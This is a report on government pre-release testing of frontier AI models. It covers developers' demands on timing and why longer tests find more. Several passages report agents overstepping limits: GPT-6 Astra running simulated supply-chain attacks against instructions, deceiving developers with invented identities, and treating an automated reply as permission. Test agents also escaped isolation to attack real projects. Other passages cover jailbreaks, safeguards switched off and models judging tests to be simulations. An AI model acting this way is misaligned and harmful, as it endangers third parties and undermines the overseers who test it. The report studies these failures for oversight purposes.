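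AISI then built a safer test of the same kind of behaviour for OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra. AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra had to solve a difficult security exercise after earlier attempts had failed, and it appeared that someone had left the internet connection on by accident. The connection was simulated, and other AI models generated every response that seemed to come from the internet.

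GPT-6 Astra went through with a full attack of this kind in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI ran the test with the classifiers that should block such activity switched off.

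AISI published these figures on 28 September, but OpenAI had reported an earlier set on 3 September, the day the release began. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a rate of 60 out of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and 2 out of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. AISI was still running follow-up experiments then, which may explain why its later figure is so much higher. Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but a company that runs an agent thousands of times a day could not rely on them alone.

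Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even though it had recognised the reply as automatic.

The best reason to doubt the result is that Astra often described the test as a possible simulation, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. If it attacked only when it had correctly identified its environment as simulated, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves on real systems. But other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them. Astra could make the same mistake, so these descriptions are only partly reassuring.

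In AISI's simulation, Astra committed supply-chain attacks more than four times as often as its predecessor, but OpenAI concluded from its own tests that Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authority. In one test, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut 55.4% of the time and Astra never did.

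Both results can be right, because OpenAI's test had two planted targets, while AISI's had a whole imitation internet with people to deceive. OpenAI acknowledged that the absence of attacks on its targets was limited evidence about other situations. Still, anyone who had seen only the company's tests would have been much less worried about Astra, which makes this the best recent example of what an outside tester adds.

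### Fixes and other effects

Fixes are the most direct evidence that testing changes something. OpenAI said in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that its work with the two governments had led to "real-world security improvements". It mentioned joint attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse and a quick process for fixing the flaws testers found.

Its detailed example concerns CAISI and ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two new flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. Its staff first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but they kept working and built an attack that succeeded about half the time. Early access to the product had helped the team understand the system, but they discovered the flaws after launch, in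 the released version.

Safeguards have also become harder to defeat. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, an account of AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried, and those safeguards varied widely in quality.

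AISI can claim some credit for this improvement, because it had been attacking safeguards and telling developers about the weaknesses. But developers also run their own tests, hire other outsiders and have commercial reasons to avoid a scandal, and nobody has measured how much of the improvement came from AISI. The number of hours needed to break a safeguard also depends on the attackers' tools. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a safeguard that takes an expert hours to break may not hold up as well against software.

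The models' abilities were rising at the same time. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Better safeguards therefore do not necessarily mean the models have become safer overall.

The July incidents changed how people run the tests. OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing and concentrate on higher-risk evaluations, CyberScoop reported. On 1 October, AISI announced security changes to its own evaluations, which had given models a route to the real internet while testing them for dangerous behaviour.

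Other parts of government also use AISI's test results, which can give the kind of early warning its founders had in mind. In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a well-defended simulated company network. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging British organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

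### Has AISI ever stopped a release?

Neither of the two tests described above stopped a release. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet after both governments had got past its safeguards. OpenAI released Astra and included AISI's results in the system card. OpenAI had tightened its controls on the model beforehand, but said it did so because of a July attack by its agents on the AI platform Hugging Face and its own finding that Astra might be exceptionally dangerous at hacking.

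A delay would be harder to detect, because a company can move a launch date without giving a reason. It can also fix a problem that AISI found without mentioning AISI. The two launches show that a model can be released despite bad results, but AISI's testing may still have influenced other launches without the public knowing.

### Does passing a test make a model safe?

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies data and AI, argued in 2024 that tests like these do not show that a model is safe. AISI largely agrees, and wrote that year that its tests were not "government safety certificates", but that governments could use them to learn about growing risks and decide when to step in.

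This is a good answer as far as AISI's own claims go, but a company can still mention government testing at a launch and let customers assume that the model passed.

AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research, but it tested only the situations its staff thought to try. They built the supply-chain test, for instance, because other models had already carried out supply-chain attacks. AISI said that finding failures no earlier model has shown is an "urgent and open technical question".

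## What have developers asked for on timing, clarity and access?

Developers have asked the British government for quicker tests, clearer procedures and less duplication of tests between countries. Their best-known complaint became public in February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit. By October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were also telling Parliament that they wanted binding rules.

### The complaint of February 2024

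On 7 February 2024 the Financial Times reported that large AI companies were pressing AISI to test their models faster. The companies were Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, according to The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. The Financial Times relied on unnamed people close to the companies, so readers could not tell who was complaining or whether all four companies wanted the same thing. Gale (2024), in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*, listed the companies as participants in the Bletchley agreement and did not attribute the complaint to any one of them. The Financial Times story is good evidence that people in the industry were impatient, but weaker evidence of what any particular company wanted.

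OpenAI and Meta declined to comment, according to LatestLY (2024), an Indian news site. Google DeepMind did not complain. It said the British government had access to its most capable models for safety research and to build long-term expertise.

The unnamed sources said the companies wanted to know what AISI hoped to learn from its tests, how long they would take, what feedback to expect and what would happen if AISI found a risk. The Bletchley statement had left all of this open. The sources also pointed out that no law required a company to change or delay a product because of AISI's findings.

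Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, replied on LinkedIn that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released" and that AISI was putting this into practice, according to Gale. He was defending AISI's right to test, which the companies had not disputed. A government spokesperson came closer to answering the companies, saying that AISI would share its findings "as appropriate" and that, if it found risks, the government would expect companies "to take any relevant action ahead of launching". The spokesperson did not define relevant action or say how long a test might last.

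AISI may simply have been short of staff. Two days before the story appeared, Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that the institute had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The team was testing released models and unreleased ones such as Google's Gemini Ultra, according to Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*. AISI had also set aside £1 million to test whether prompts could bypass chatbots' safeguards and whether chatbots could be used for spear-phishing, which means sending a victim a fake message tailored to them.

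AISI answered some of the companies' questions in October 2024, when it published which areas it tests and roughly how long testing takes. It still would not reveal the exact test questions, but a company can plan a launch without them if it knows which version of the model AISI needs, for how long, and when the results will arrive.

### Two meanings of "faster"

Developers have asked AISI to finish testing sooner. Testers also want to avoid a rush before launch, but they want to do so by receiving the model earlier.

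Suppose a company plans to launch a model on 30 June and gives it to AISI on 20 June, but the tests take three weeks. To keep the launch date, AISI could cut its tests to ten days, or the company could hand over the model by 9 June. Otherwise, the company can choose whether to launch late or launch without the full results, because the testing is voluntary.

To finish testing sooner, AISI has to hire more staff, automate more of its work or drop the slow tests. If the company instead provides the model earlier, it has to show outsiders an unfinished product, support them for longer and accept that some results may not apply to the version it releases.

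AISI has already done much of what the companies wanted by preparing its tests before it receives a model. This saves days, but can't make up for getting the model too late.

Both sides benefit from faster feedback during a test. A company can do more with a warning about one weak safeguard two weeks before launch than with a complete report the night before. By 2025, OpenAI and the government testers had set up a quick process for fixing such flaws, which at least partly addresses this part of the 2024 complaint.

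### How long do testers get?

Very few figures on testing time are public. The best-known come from a 2025 Financial Times report, summarised in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which said OpenAI was giving its safety evaluators only days to test new models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. These evaluators were testing for OpenAI, and the figures do not show how long any government had.

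The table lists company and government testing separately. Where the source gives no length, the table gives whatever is known about the timing.

| Release | Model | Tester | Time before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI's evaluators | Six months | City AM |
| 2025 | New OpenAI models | OpenAI's evaluators | Days, sometimes less than a week | City AM |
| October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AISI and its US counterpart | Described only as limited | The institutes' joint report |
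| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues, citing the system card |
| 2025 | Gemini 3 | AISI | Had access, length not given | Parallel Parliament |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | AISI | None | ITPro |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Had access, length not given; follow-up experiments unfinished at release | ITPro; OpenAI's system card |

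Only the Claude Sonnet 4.5 entry gives a rough length for a test by AISI, and that is public because Anthropic chose to include it in a system card. The government has been unwilling to supply the missing details. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a January 2026 written question to ministers. The questioner noted that Google DeepMind had shared Gemini 3 with AISI before deployment and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, answered that the government did not give a "running commentary" on models being tested.

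The drop from six months to a few days therefore cannot show that AISI's testing windows have become shorter. It is also weak evidence about OpenAI, because it compares one model with the company's general practice two years later. But the Claude Sonnet 4.5 test shows that AISI sometimes gets very little time. Less than a week is about enough to run AISI's quickest automated tests, but not to check and write up the results, and it is far short of the roughly four weeks that Charnock and colleagues set as a minimum.

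Developers now release models so often that a four-week minimum would be hard to fit in. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day OpenAI introduced two new models, ITPro reported. If AISI had tested each model for four weeks before launch, it would have been testing all four at once for at least part of the time. Earlier access could prevent launch delays, but AISI would need enough staff to test the models simultaneously.

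It can be unclear whether a test took place before deployment, because a company may open a model to the public as a preview or an experiment and argue that it has not yet deployed it. In an open letter, the campaign group PauseAI (2025) asked Google DeepMind to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. It also asked the company to publish, for each model, which government agencies and other outsiders had tested it and exactly when. That information would fill many of the gaps in the table above.

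### Why developers want short windows

Competition is the obvious reason. City AM attributed OpenAI's shorter tests to its race with Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. A company that waits a month while a rival launches may lose customers, and it gains little from waiting unless the tests find a problem.

OpenAI instead defended its practice by saying that it now used automated tools and tested "near final" versions of its models. The argument about automation is fair for some tests, because a computer can run thousands of written questions or hacking exercises overnight. A day of testing in 2025 may therefore have covered more than a day in 2023. But automation helps much less with tests that depend on people, such as an expert spending days trying to break a safeguard or a study of whether novices do better with a model's help.

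OpenAI's second argument partly supports the testers. A company that tests a near-final version can start before the model is finished, as AISI wants to do. If that version is good enough for OpenAI's own safety tests, it should usually be good enough for AISI to start on too. OpenAI could still object to sharing an unannounced model outside the company, but that objection would be about secrecy rather than the quality of the test.

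One of OpenAI's testers called the shorter windows "reckless" and thought the company should be getting more cautious as its models became more powerful. Some of its researchers said it no longer rigorously tested whether its models could help with biological weapons. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do, and that all of them were rushing. The current staff were anonymous, so their claims deserve the same caution as those of the companies' anonymous sources in 2024.

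Developers also had practical doubts. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico in April 2024 that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". His company was then working with AISI on how to do it. Testing required decisions about which version to test, how to connect it and what to do with the results, and no government had tested an unreleased frontier model before.

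### One test for every country?

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, argued against repeated testing. He told Politico in 2024 that AI companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction", and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

He had some reason to worry. Pinsent Masons noted that the Bletchley arrangements envisaged tests by agencies in ten countries and the European Union. If each agency wanted its own month with a model, a company would have to support eleven teams and protect its secrets at each agency.

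On 1 April 2024, Britain and the United States agreed to develop tests together, share information and exchange staff, according to the UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024). Even so, Anthropic had two sets of testers when the two countries' institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn. The duplication was useful because the American and British hacking tests ranked the model differently.

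Microsoft and Meta made a broader version of Clegg's argument to a parliamentary committee on human rights in February 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*, Microsoft's Ginny Badanes worried that a patchwork of national approaches might not address the main risks, and called for common international standards. Rob Sherman of Meta said his company did not build separate models for different countries. They were discussing regulation in general, but Sherman's point applies well to testing, because the UK and US governments have little reason to run the same biology tests on a model sold in both countries.

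If developers dealt mainly with the American institute, as Clegg wanted, Britain would depend on Washington to share what it found. In September 2026, according to ITPro, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American officials had tested them. A single test would suit Britain only if Britain could help design it and see the full results in time to act on them.

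### Standards, secrets and publication

Some developers want common standards to settle procedures. In September 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for industry-led safety standards developed alongside government oversight, according to *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026). They said this could reduce cyber risks without a "race to the bottom" between companies.

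A standard could settle most of the questions from February 2024 by specifying which version of a model testers receive, how many days they get and when they report. But if the companies write it, they could set a short testing period. AISI has a chance to make its own case, because it is expected to publish proposed international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

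To protect their secrets, companies refused to give British officials their models' weights even before AISI existed. In September 2026 the Commons business committee sent OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta ten questions, some about AISI's access to models and training data, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). Its account of the hearing that followed does not mention any of the four offering training data.

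Evidence that developers want control over publication is mostly indirect, because the detailed terms of AISI's access are secret. The government also prefers secrecy, as Narayan's answer in January showed. A company may have good reasons to hide an unannounced product from its rivals, but once the product is on sale, those reasons no longer justify hiding how many days AISI spent testing it.

### What the companies told MPs in October 2026

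The four companies gave evidence to the business committee on 13 October 2026. Beforehand, the committee had asked whether companies should decide for themselves which models need independent testing or whether the law should require it (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). MPs first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then asked the companies to respond to that evidence. AISI and senior officials gave evidence last.

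Lord Booth-Smith, Anthropic's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said that rules should be mandatory and that voluntary commitments were not enough. His counterpart at OpenAI, Tom Duff Gordon, was more cautious and thought some requirements should be mandatory, beginning with incident reporting. He supported an international convention and said that relying on voluntary commitments for the most advanced models was not a good long-term plan.

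Google DeepMind and Meta did not join them. When MPs asked Owen Larter of Google DeepMind whether he supported a mandatory legal framework, he replied that the company's priority was to work on standards. Sherman, speaking for Meta, welcomed the fact that Britain already had regulators for particular sectors. Infobae took both answers as refusals to support binding rules, though neither man is quoted as opposing them outright. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, complained the next day of "disarray among the tech giants" in its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

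A developer can support binding rules without supporting compulsory testing before release. Duff Gordon's example was incident reporting, which starts after something has gone wrong. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the company's position clearer in an essay on what AI laws should contain. IBTimes UK reported that his principles included testing, auditing and independent evaluators.

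MPs at the hearing also returned to a difficult question from 2024, asking what the companies would do if AISI or the intelligence services told them that a model was dangerous. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, Duff Gordon said OpenAI would look into the warning at once and treat it as a matter of the highest importance. It could stop training the model, pause its deployment or decide not to release it. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence of danger.

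Both men added that other firms sometimes host their models, in which case the developer may not be able to switch them off. Before release, the developer usually still controls every copy, so a warning from AISI is easiest to act on then. But the company would decide whether the evidence was convincing. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, confirmed to the committee that his institute could not stop a release.

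Duff Gordon said OpenAI had scrapped the release of its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because "it didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. This shows that OpenAI will sometimes cancel a launch over its own concerns about a model, but not whether it would do so if AISI were worried and its own staff were not. In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company assessments differ.

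Neither Infobae nor LBC reports that any of the four companies asked for quicker tests at the hearing or offered AISI a minimum number of days.

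## What does a longer test find, and what does it cost?

With more time, testers can repeat a task, let the model work on it for longer, improve its tools, attack its safeguards and check the version customers will get. AISI has measured some of these effects, mostly in hacking tests, and found them to be large. Computing costs little compared with staff and building new tests. The cost of delaying a launch is much less clear.

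### More attempts

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company's network to measure how well a model can attack it. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

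Suppose AISI had only had time for three attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.3, that is 34% for three attempts and 3% for ten. The table gives this chance for other success rates, along with the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success.

| True success rate | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 30 attempts | Attempts needed |
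|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 4 |
| 30% | 34% | 3% | Under 0.1% | 9 |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 4% | 29 |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 74% | 299 |

With three attempts, AISI could easily have concluded that no model could finish the range, though the number of steps completed would still have been a strong hint that one might.

The bottom rows matter because an attacker can repeat attempts too. If a method works 1% of the time, an attacker who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, as long as the failures don't alert the victim. A tester who sees the method fail ten times in a row could easily miss that danger.

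The calculation assumes that p stays the same across attempts, that attempts are independent, and that the testers recognise every success. The 30% figure is also rough, because three successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%.

The most doubtful assumption is that the attempts are independent. All ten use the same model, software and network, so one faulty tool can spoil them all, and ten more attempts would fail for the same reason. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes refusals and problems with tools that AISI's staff found when they reviewed 6,390 records of earlier tests. Testers therefore have to find out why a model failed before counting the failure as evidence that it lacks the ability.

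### More computing power per attempt

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Testers usually stop an attempt once the model has used a fixed number of tokens. This limit used to have little effect on results, because older models got stuck early and extra tokens rarely helped.

By March 2026 that had changed, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes experiments by the institute and the security company Irregular. Recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allowed. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let them solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain required about twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

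AISI's follow-up briefing in July, *More compute, more capability*, covered more subjects and measured how far a test with a small token budget can understate what models can do. One of its measures is the 80% time horizon. AISI rates each task by how long a skilled person would need for it, then estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. A minister who saw only the result from the smaller budget would think the models could do about two hours of an expert's work, when they could do nearly two working days of it.

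The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low budget hides more of their ability. AISI found that, for models released over the previous year, the trend in the best models' horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A government that always used the lower budget could compare models consistently and still underestimate the speed of progress.

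Extra tokens help on only some tasks. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25%, while on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks this is because a model benefits most when it can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying out an attack. If so, bigger budgets should improve results more on hacking tests than on tests of written advice about biology, though AISI has not shown this for biology.

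*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also finds that the best use of a larger compute budget depends on the test. Letting a model submit several answers helped on most benchmarks, but the benefit of longer attempts, parallel attempts and external feedback varied much more. The paper recommends comparing models at equal budgets across a wide range, because a single score depends on the rules of the test as well as the model.

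More attempts cannot make up for a token budget that is too small. No model AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Under a limit of 10 million, the p in the formula would have been zero for those models, however many attempts they made. AISI gave Mythos Preview 100 million tokens per attempt, and it was still making progress when it reached the limit, so even the April result probably understated what it could do.

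A tester can also set the limit too high and pay to continue attempts that went wrong hours earlier. Irregular suggests choosing a budget by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as more attempts succeed, and rises again when extra tokens go to hopeless attempts. The method is a sensible way to avoid waste, but the budget it picks is the one that suits an attacker who wants value for money. A hostile government might pay far more for one success, and a national security test should allow for that.

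MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) pointed out that low-budget tests could distort decisions about whether to release a model. AISI now tests models at several budgets. It is also trying to predict the results of higher-budget runs from lower-budget ones, but in July it still listed this as an open question.

### Better tools and expert attacks

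Testers can also use extra time to improve the scaffold, the software around a model. In the March experiments, AISI used a tool that condenses the record of a model's earlier work so the model can keep track of a long attempt. AISI could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the software and how much from the models.

Testers who attack safeguards also need time after they find a weakness, because the developer has to fix it and the testers then have to attack the repaired version. A jailbreak found two days before launch may leave time for a quick fix but hardly any to check whether a small change to the jailbreak gets around the fix.

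OpenAI did several rounds of this while preparing GPT-6 Astra, using automated attacks to look for universal jailbreaks and training the model to resist them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company also reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that later changes had not reopened an old gap.

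These are the company's own figures, and they cover only attacks it already knew about. An outside expert with two more weeks might find a new one. AISI's testers now need several hours to find a universal jailbreak, so a team with a single afternoon might report that a safeguard had held when a few more hours of testing would have broken it. But neither AISI nor OpenAI appears to have published how many more weaknesses testers find in a fourth week than in a first. It is reasonable to infer that experts should get more time, but much better data supports larger computing budgets.

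### The version that testers get

During training, a developer saves successive versions of a model, called checkpoints. Outside testers often get one of these because the final version doesn't exist yet, so their results may not apply to the model that customers receive.

In May 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported tests of a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The checkpoint finished one range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The version AISI tested in April had never completed Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

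The increase from 3 to 6 is weak evidence on its own. If you shuffled all 20 attempts and split them into two groups of ten, the second group would get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time by luck. The Cooling Tower result and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* both make a real improvement more likely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from a much stronger version that Anthropic gave to participants in Project Glasswing, a limited release. It says the early checkpoint was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at hacking. That fits GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives as 3 of 10.

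People who argued in spring 2026 about whether Mythos Preview was exceptional were therefore sometimes talking about different models. Governments should reserve some testing time for the final version. Most of the work on an early checkpoint remains useful, because the testers have already connected the model, fixed their tools and learned where to look. They can repeat just the few tests where a changed result would matter most.

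### Zero Energy

By April, The Last Ones was becoming too easy. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does secret commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built a weak route into its earlier ranges for the model to find, but not into this one. The models started without login details, and AISI told them to gain control of the research systems but gave no advice on how.

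| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 that finished |
| Median running time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median cost of using the model | $168 | $429 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on the cybersecurity range took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. "It was solved the first time we used it," the institute wrote, as quoted by The Jakarta Post.

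AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the range from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released it. Four days were plenty because the range was ready and the model succeeded every time. A brief test can establish that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is most misleading when it finds none. Making a convincing case that a model lacks an ability takes many more attempts, larger budgets and better tools, and even then a failure may be the testers' fault rather than a limit of the model.

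The results have several caveats, most of which AISI states itself. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so an ordinary customer could not have got the same help. The network had automatic protection but no security team watching it or responding to the attack. Help Net Security adds that a standard Windows password defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and that the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, had no real users and did not use cloud services, unlike most company networks today.

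AISI also made a mistake in the network settings, which gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. The models still had no login details, but they did not have to break in from outside. The next version will have stronger barriers and two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

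Although the network was easier to attack than many real ones, AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because better software around the model, a larger budget or a human expert steering it might have improved the results. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) concluded that the newest models could perhaps break into some British companies' networks by themselves, but that the test did not prove they could reliably break into well-defended ones.

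Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports another outside test, in which the model attacked real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the highest category, called elite. Yet it solved AISI's hardest range every time. The targets are too different for these results to contradict each other, but anyone who relied on a single test would have a poor idea of the model's limits.

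### Running time, staff or building tests?

The computing for Zero Energy cost little by a government's standards. If the average run cost about as much as the median run, the 23 successful runs cost less than $7,000 in total, or about two weeks' pay at the top salary in AISI's August job advertisement. Smaller tasks cost even less. In March, AISI put the cost of an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens at about $10 on average and under $60 at most. At that average, five attempts at each of its 95 narrow hacking tasks would cost just under $5,000.

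More attempts also need not take much longer, because testers can run them at the same time. Twelve runs of 15.4 hours would take more than a week if done one after another, but AISI finished them in four days at most. Going from three attempts to ten is among the easiest improvements a tester can make, though the developer has to allow the extra use of its model, which may take up computers it needs for its own work.

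Running time becomes a more serious problem as tasks get longer, because testers cannot split a single attempt into parts and run them at once. AISI estimates that an AI agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a person a week. In its median run on Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours. At the same speed and price, an attempt that used a billion tokens would take about nine days and cost about $2,300. The cost would still be manageable, but AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is too short for such an attempt. Faster models would help, but they would also be more capable, which would give testers a reason to set longer tasks.

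Staff time already limits testing. AISI's automated tests of a single model can produce thousands of transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long. Reading the 6,390 transcripts in AISI's study at ten minutes each would take one person more than six months of full-time work. Software can pick out the passages worth reading, and AISI has also released a tool, optstop, that ends a series of runs once the result is precise enough and shifts the saved effort to where the uncertainty is greater. But expert judgement is hard to automate, and it is most needed when several developers are about to launch at once.

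Building new ranges looks like the tightest limit on hacking tests. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, and the first models to solve it did so on every attempt. If every new model scores 100%, AISI can no longer use the range to tell which is better or how fast they are improving. AISI will have to build a harder one, and the Zero Energy results suggest that even experienced builders can misjudge how long a range will stay useful.

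A longer testing window does little about this. AISI started on its harder ranges after publishing the Mythos Preview results in mid-April, so it probably finished Zero Energy around mid-September or later. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Even with an extra week or two before launch, AISI would probably not have had the test that best revealed the model's ability. OpenAI had already given Astra its highest rating for cyber danger, and AISI's later results supported that rating, so the delay did not leave OpenAI unaware of the risk. A similar delay might have left a more careless company unaware, or OpenAI itself with a different model.

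With more money, AISI could build ranges faster by having several teams work on different ones. Developers could help by telling AISI months ahead what they expect a new model to be able to do. Neither change would require delaying a launch.

### The dangers of thorough testing

The conditions that make a test realistic can also make it dangerous. In AISI's cyber tests of July 2026, agents acted against real people and organisations in 19 incidents across 10 of 122 runs, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the incidents, and the other two involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

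In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to persuade one of its maintainers. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm from any of the incidents. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, so the figures are weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer would see such behaviour.

They are more informative about the risk of testing. Incidents occurred in about 8% of runs. If every run carried that risk independently, a test with ten runs would have a 57% chance of at least one incident. That figure is only an illustration, because the two models probably had different rates and the runs were alike in many ways. More attempts give testers a better chance of finding an ability, but they also make an accident more likely. Longer attempts may also add to the danger, because they give an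 agent more time to stray outside its task.

Private testers have had the same trouble. In August a misconfiguration during a test by Irregular let a Meta model reach the internet, where it exploited a weakness in another organisation's service. During the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the company's own testing system. These tests, unlike AISI's, were supposed to be isolated from the internet, so cutting the connection is necessary but not always enough.

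AISI kept the internet off for Zero Energy, which made the test less realistic. That seems worthwhile for most questions, and testers can imitate parts of the internet when they need them, as AISI later did with Astra. But building a convincing imitation also takes staff and time. A company that cuts a test from three weeks to one may save on the runs but lose the days its testers needed to check that the agents couldn't escape.

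### What does delay cost?

A longer test can delay a model's launch unless testers get the model earlier. During a delay, developers lose sales, rivals may catch up, and people who would have used the model for good purposes have to wait.

The loss of sales is easy to exaggerate, because most customers keep paying for the previous model if a new one launches a month late. The company loses only the extra income the new model would have brought in, and any customers who leave for a competitor and stay there. That could still be a lot of money in a market where the best model changes every few weeks. The developers have figures that would show how much, but the reported complaints about slow testing did not include any, so the public does not know the size of the loss.

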